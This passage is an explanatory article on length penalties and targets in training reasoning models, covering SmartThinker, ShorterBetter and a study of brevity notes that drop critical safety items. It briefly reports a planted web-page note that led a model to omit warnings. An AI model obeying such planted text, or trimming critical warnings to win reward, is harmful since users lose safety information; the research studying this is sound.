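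The main objection to such results is that harder questions lead to longer reasoning. Suppose a model spends 300 tokens on trick questions that look easy and gets 60% right, spends 1,000 on ordinary questions and gets 90% right, and spends 4,000 on hard ones and gets 50% right. Accuracy then peaks at 1,000 tokens even if reasoning length doesn't affect accuracy on any single question. Rao and colleagues accept the objection and say that length isn't the cause of the pattern in their data.

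Comparing several samples for the same question controls for the question's difficulty. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) drew ten samples per question from two models with 1.5 billion parameters each, using school mathematics problems from GSM8K and harder, competition-style problems from MATH. They ranked each question's samples by length and computed the accuracy at each rank across all questions.

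| Model and test | Most accurate rank (1 = shortest of ten) | Average tokens when correct | Average tokens when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, GSM8K | 4 | 667 | 842 |
| R1-Distill, MATH | 2 | 2,907 | 6,521 |
| DeepScaleR, GSM8K | 2 | 1,375 | 3,069 |
| DeepScaleR, MATH | 1 | 2,460 | 6,106 |

The objection applies to the token averages, which mix easy and hard questions, but not to the ranks. Only one of the four ranks is clearly in the interior. A peak at the second-shortest of ten samples is hard to distinguish from a steady decline, and for DeepScaleR on MATH the shortest sample was the best. The results are much better evidence that accuracy falls with length than that it first rises.

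Even the fall in accuracy at long lengths may be partly artificial. Su and colleagues stopped every sample at about 8,000 tokens. Incorrect samples on MATH averaged over 6,000, so the limit probably cut off many of them before they reached an answer. Mistakes can also make samples longer, even within a single question. A model that makes a mistake early may go back and try again, and the long sample is then wrong because of the mistake, not the extra tokens.

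Experiments that change the length are more informative, and they suggest that long reasoning is more often wasteful than harmful. Aggarwal and Welleck tested the same problems with budgets from 512 to 3,600 tokens, and accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the length, with no downturn. Su and colleagues fine-tuned their models to prefer the shorter of two samples, whether or not it was correct. Responses became about 30% to 60% shorter, while accuracy fluctuated but did not fall much. Accuracy should have risen if long reasoning had been causing many of the errors.

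These experiments used small models and mathematics problems, so an optimum may well exist for larger models or other tasks, or at greater lengths. Su and colleagues also cite a proof by Yuyang Wu and colleagues that an optimal reasoning length exists. But a developer can justify a cap on reasoning by the compute it saves, without showing that accuracy peaks.

### Setting the target from sampled answers

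No single target length suits all questions. GRPO already draws several samples per question, so a developer can use them to set a target for each one. ShorterBetter, a method by Yi, Wang and Li, sets the target to the length of the shortest correct sample. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) object in *SmartThinker* that this sample may be a lucky guess, far shorter than the model's other correct answers.

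SmartThinker instead estimates the length at which an answer is most likely to be correct. Suppose that the lengths of all samples for a question follow a normal distribution with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and that the lengths of the correct ones follow another with μ₂ and σ₂. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a sample of length *L* is correct is proportional to the second density divided by the first. If σ₂ is smaller than σ₁, this ratio has a single peak at

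$$T=\mu_2+\frac{\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2}\,(\mu_2-\mu_1).$$

The target is the mean length of the correct samples, shifted further away from the mean length of all samples. For example, if the correct samples have 1,500, 2,000, 2,400, 2,600 and 3,000 tokens and the wrong ones have 3,500, 4,000 and 5,000, the overall mean is 3,000 with a standard deviation of about 1,060, and the correct mean is 2,300 with a standard deviation of about 510. The target is then about 2,090 tokens, while ShorterBetter's would be 1,500.

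SmartThinker penalises only correct samples that are longer than the target, so the target acts as a cap that varies by question. The method sets α separately for each group, at the largest value that leaves no correct sample below the group's average reward. In the example, α is about 0.00054 per token. The 3,000-token sample then scores 0.51, which equals the group's average, so training neither encourages nor discourages it.

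When all eight samples are correct, this rule sets α to zero, which prevents the small-penalty problem described above but also removes any pressure towards shorter reasoning. Yet long reasoning is most obviously wasteful on easy questions like these.

| Model and method | Average tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 9,980 | 60.7% |
| 1.5B, ShorterBetter | 2,327 | 52.3% |
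| 1.5B, SmartThinker | 5,169 | 61.9% |
| 7B, before training | 8,463 | 73.1% |
| 7B, ShorterBetter | 3,491 | 68.3% |
| 7B, SmartThinker | 5,382 | 74.5% |

ShorterBetter saved far more tokens but lost five to eight percentage points of accuracy on these three mathematics tests, so targeting the length of the shortest correct response seems to shorten responses too much. SmartThinker's accuracy gains are small enough to be noise.

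Hu and colleagues also tried a symmetric version that penalises correct answers on both sides of the target. It gave 60.2% accuracy with 5,530 tokens, against 61.9% with 5,169 for the one-sided penalty. This is weak evidence for the one-sided shape, since the two differ on AIME 2025, for instance, by 0.8 points, or one response out of 120. But the direction of the difference makes sense, because there is little reason to lengthen a correct answer that is shorter than the estimated optimum.

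The estimate of the target is rough because σ₂ is very uncertain with eight samples, of which perhaps three are correct. If the estimate of σ₂ is larger than σ₁, the formula gives the length at which success is least likely, so the method uses the shortest sample instead. When Hu and colleagues drew 64 samples per question, the lengths passed a lenient test of normality for 63% of questions and a stricter one for only 20%. The method also needs answers that a program can mark as right or wrong, which most requests for advice or a cover letter don't have.

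### What a shorter response leaves out

A response of the right length can still have the wrong content. Cahyono (2026) tested this in *Remembered as Brief* with 100 everyday decisions about matters such as health, money and safety. Each decision has two or three critical items, which could change the decision or protect the user, and two or three optional ones. In one scenario, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator out of the rain, and a critical item is the danger of carbon monoxide. Five models answered with and without a stored note that the user "prefers short, simple answers".

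The second column of the next table shows the effect of this note alone. The other columns pool this note with notes that describe the user as anxious, with or without the request for brevity.

| Model | Answers missing a critical item | Median words | Critical items kept | Optional items kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% → 64% | 478 → 84 | 88% → 70% | 45% → 23% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% → 23% | 530 → 152 | 96% → 89% | 61% → 37% |
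| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% → 27% | 258 → 144 | 94% → 87% | 57% → 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% → 12% | 162 → 108 | 97% → 94% | 47% → 40% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% → 14% | 279 → 146 | 98% → 94% | 58% → 41% |

All five models cut optional items more than critical ones, but they still cut some critical ones. With the brevity note, between 78% and 96% of the answers that lacked a critical item gave no hint that anything was missing, so the user had no reason to ask for more.

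Answers written with a note about the user missed critical items more often, mostly because they were shorter. Across the five models, the gap was 14 percentage points when compared with all other answers, but only 3 points when compared with other answers of the same length. Short answers can still include critical items, though. In the generator scenario, Gemini's 23-word answer included the advice to keep the generator at least 20 feet from the house.

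When a web page contained a planted note asking for very short answers without warnings, Gemini's median answer fell to four words, and 93% of its answers missed a critical item. Unlike a length cap, a target length or band would at least penalise a four-word answer.

The study is limited as evidence about rewards because the models were following a brevity note, not training on a length reward. Language models also wrote and checked the scenarios without domain experts. When Cahyono had another model play the user and make a plan from each answer, 22% of the plans were harmful or uninformed with the note and 20% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. However, this test may understate the harm to human readers, because a capable model may already know about carbon monoxide and some people won't.

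Of the remedies Cahyono tested, deciding what to include before shortening the answer restored the most content. In these tests, the memory described an anxious user who liked brevity, and the user also asked for a simple answer. With no remedy, DeepSeek missed a critical item in 47% of answers. Instructing the model never to leave out important information lowered the rate to 31%. Having the model first list the points the user must know, without seeing the notes about the user's preferences, lowered the rate to 19%. The same two-step method lowered the rate from 68% to 44% for Gemini and from 23% to 10% for Haiku.

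Suppose a training reward falls by 0.003 for each word above the target, and a warning takes 25 words. Dropping the warning raises the reward by 0.075, so training will favour dropping it whenever it adds less than that to the reward model's score. Raising the length penalty α strengthens this incentive. The developer can remove it by granting the length reward only to responses that include the critical points, much as L1's second reward gives nothing for a wrong answer of any length.

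### Choosing a shape when the optimum is uncertain

For each kind of prompt, the developer should start from the range of ideal lengths that the tests for a peak do not rule out. If the tests found no downturn, there is no basis for a target. In that case, a cap near the longest length that people have judged is enough to keep training within the range where the reward model has some supporting data.

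If there is a downturn, the next step is to compare the costs of the two errors. Suppose a response that is too short costs *a* per doubling and one that is too long costs *b*. Moving the target up slightly saves *a* whenever the ideal is above it and costs *b* whenever the ideal is below. The expected cost is therefore lowest where

$$P(\text{ideal}<T)=\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

If responses that are too short and too long are penalized equally, the best target is the median of the plausible ideal lengths. If a missing warning makes the penalty for being too short three times as large (*a* = 3, *b* = 1), the best target is the 75th percentile, which is 283 words when the ideals are spread evenly on a log scale between 100 and 400 words. The average penalty is then 0.75 at 283 words, 1.0 at either 200 or 400, and 3.0 at 100, the shortest plausible length.

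The choice between a target and a band depends on how well the reward model scores length within the band. If its scores correctly separate questions that need 100 words from those that need 400, a band allows each response to be the right length, and the average loss could approach zero. If it simply scores longer responses higher, the band produces 400 words every time, with a loss of 1.0, and the target of 283 words is better. The developer can test this by rewriting some responses at several lengths with the same content and checking whether the length the reward model scores highest is the one people prefer. A target also suits requests for a specific number of words.

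The same rewrites show how much reward the model adds per extra word. At the upper edge, α has to be larger than that amount, but it should be small enough that no realistic reduction in length outweighs a correct answer. If no value of α satisfies both conditions, the length bias is too strong for a penalty to correct, and the developer should fix the reward model first.

Finally, the developer can do short training runs with two or three targets, for example 200, 283 and 400 words, have people compare the responses, and separately check whether any critical points are missing. If people like the responses from two targets equally and both sets pass the check, the shorter responses take less compute to generate and less time to read.
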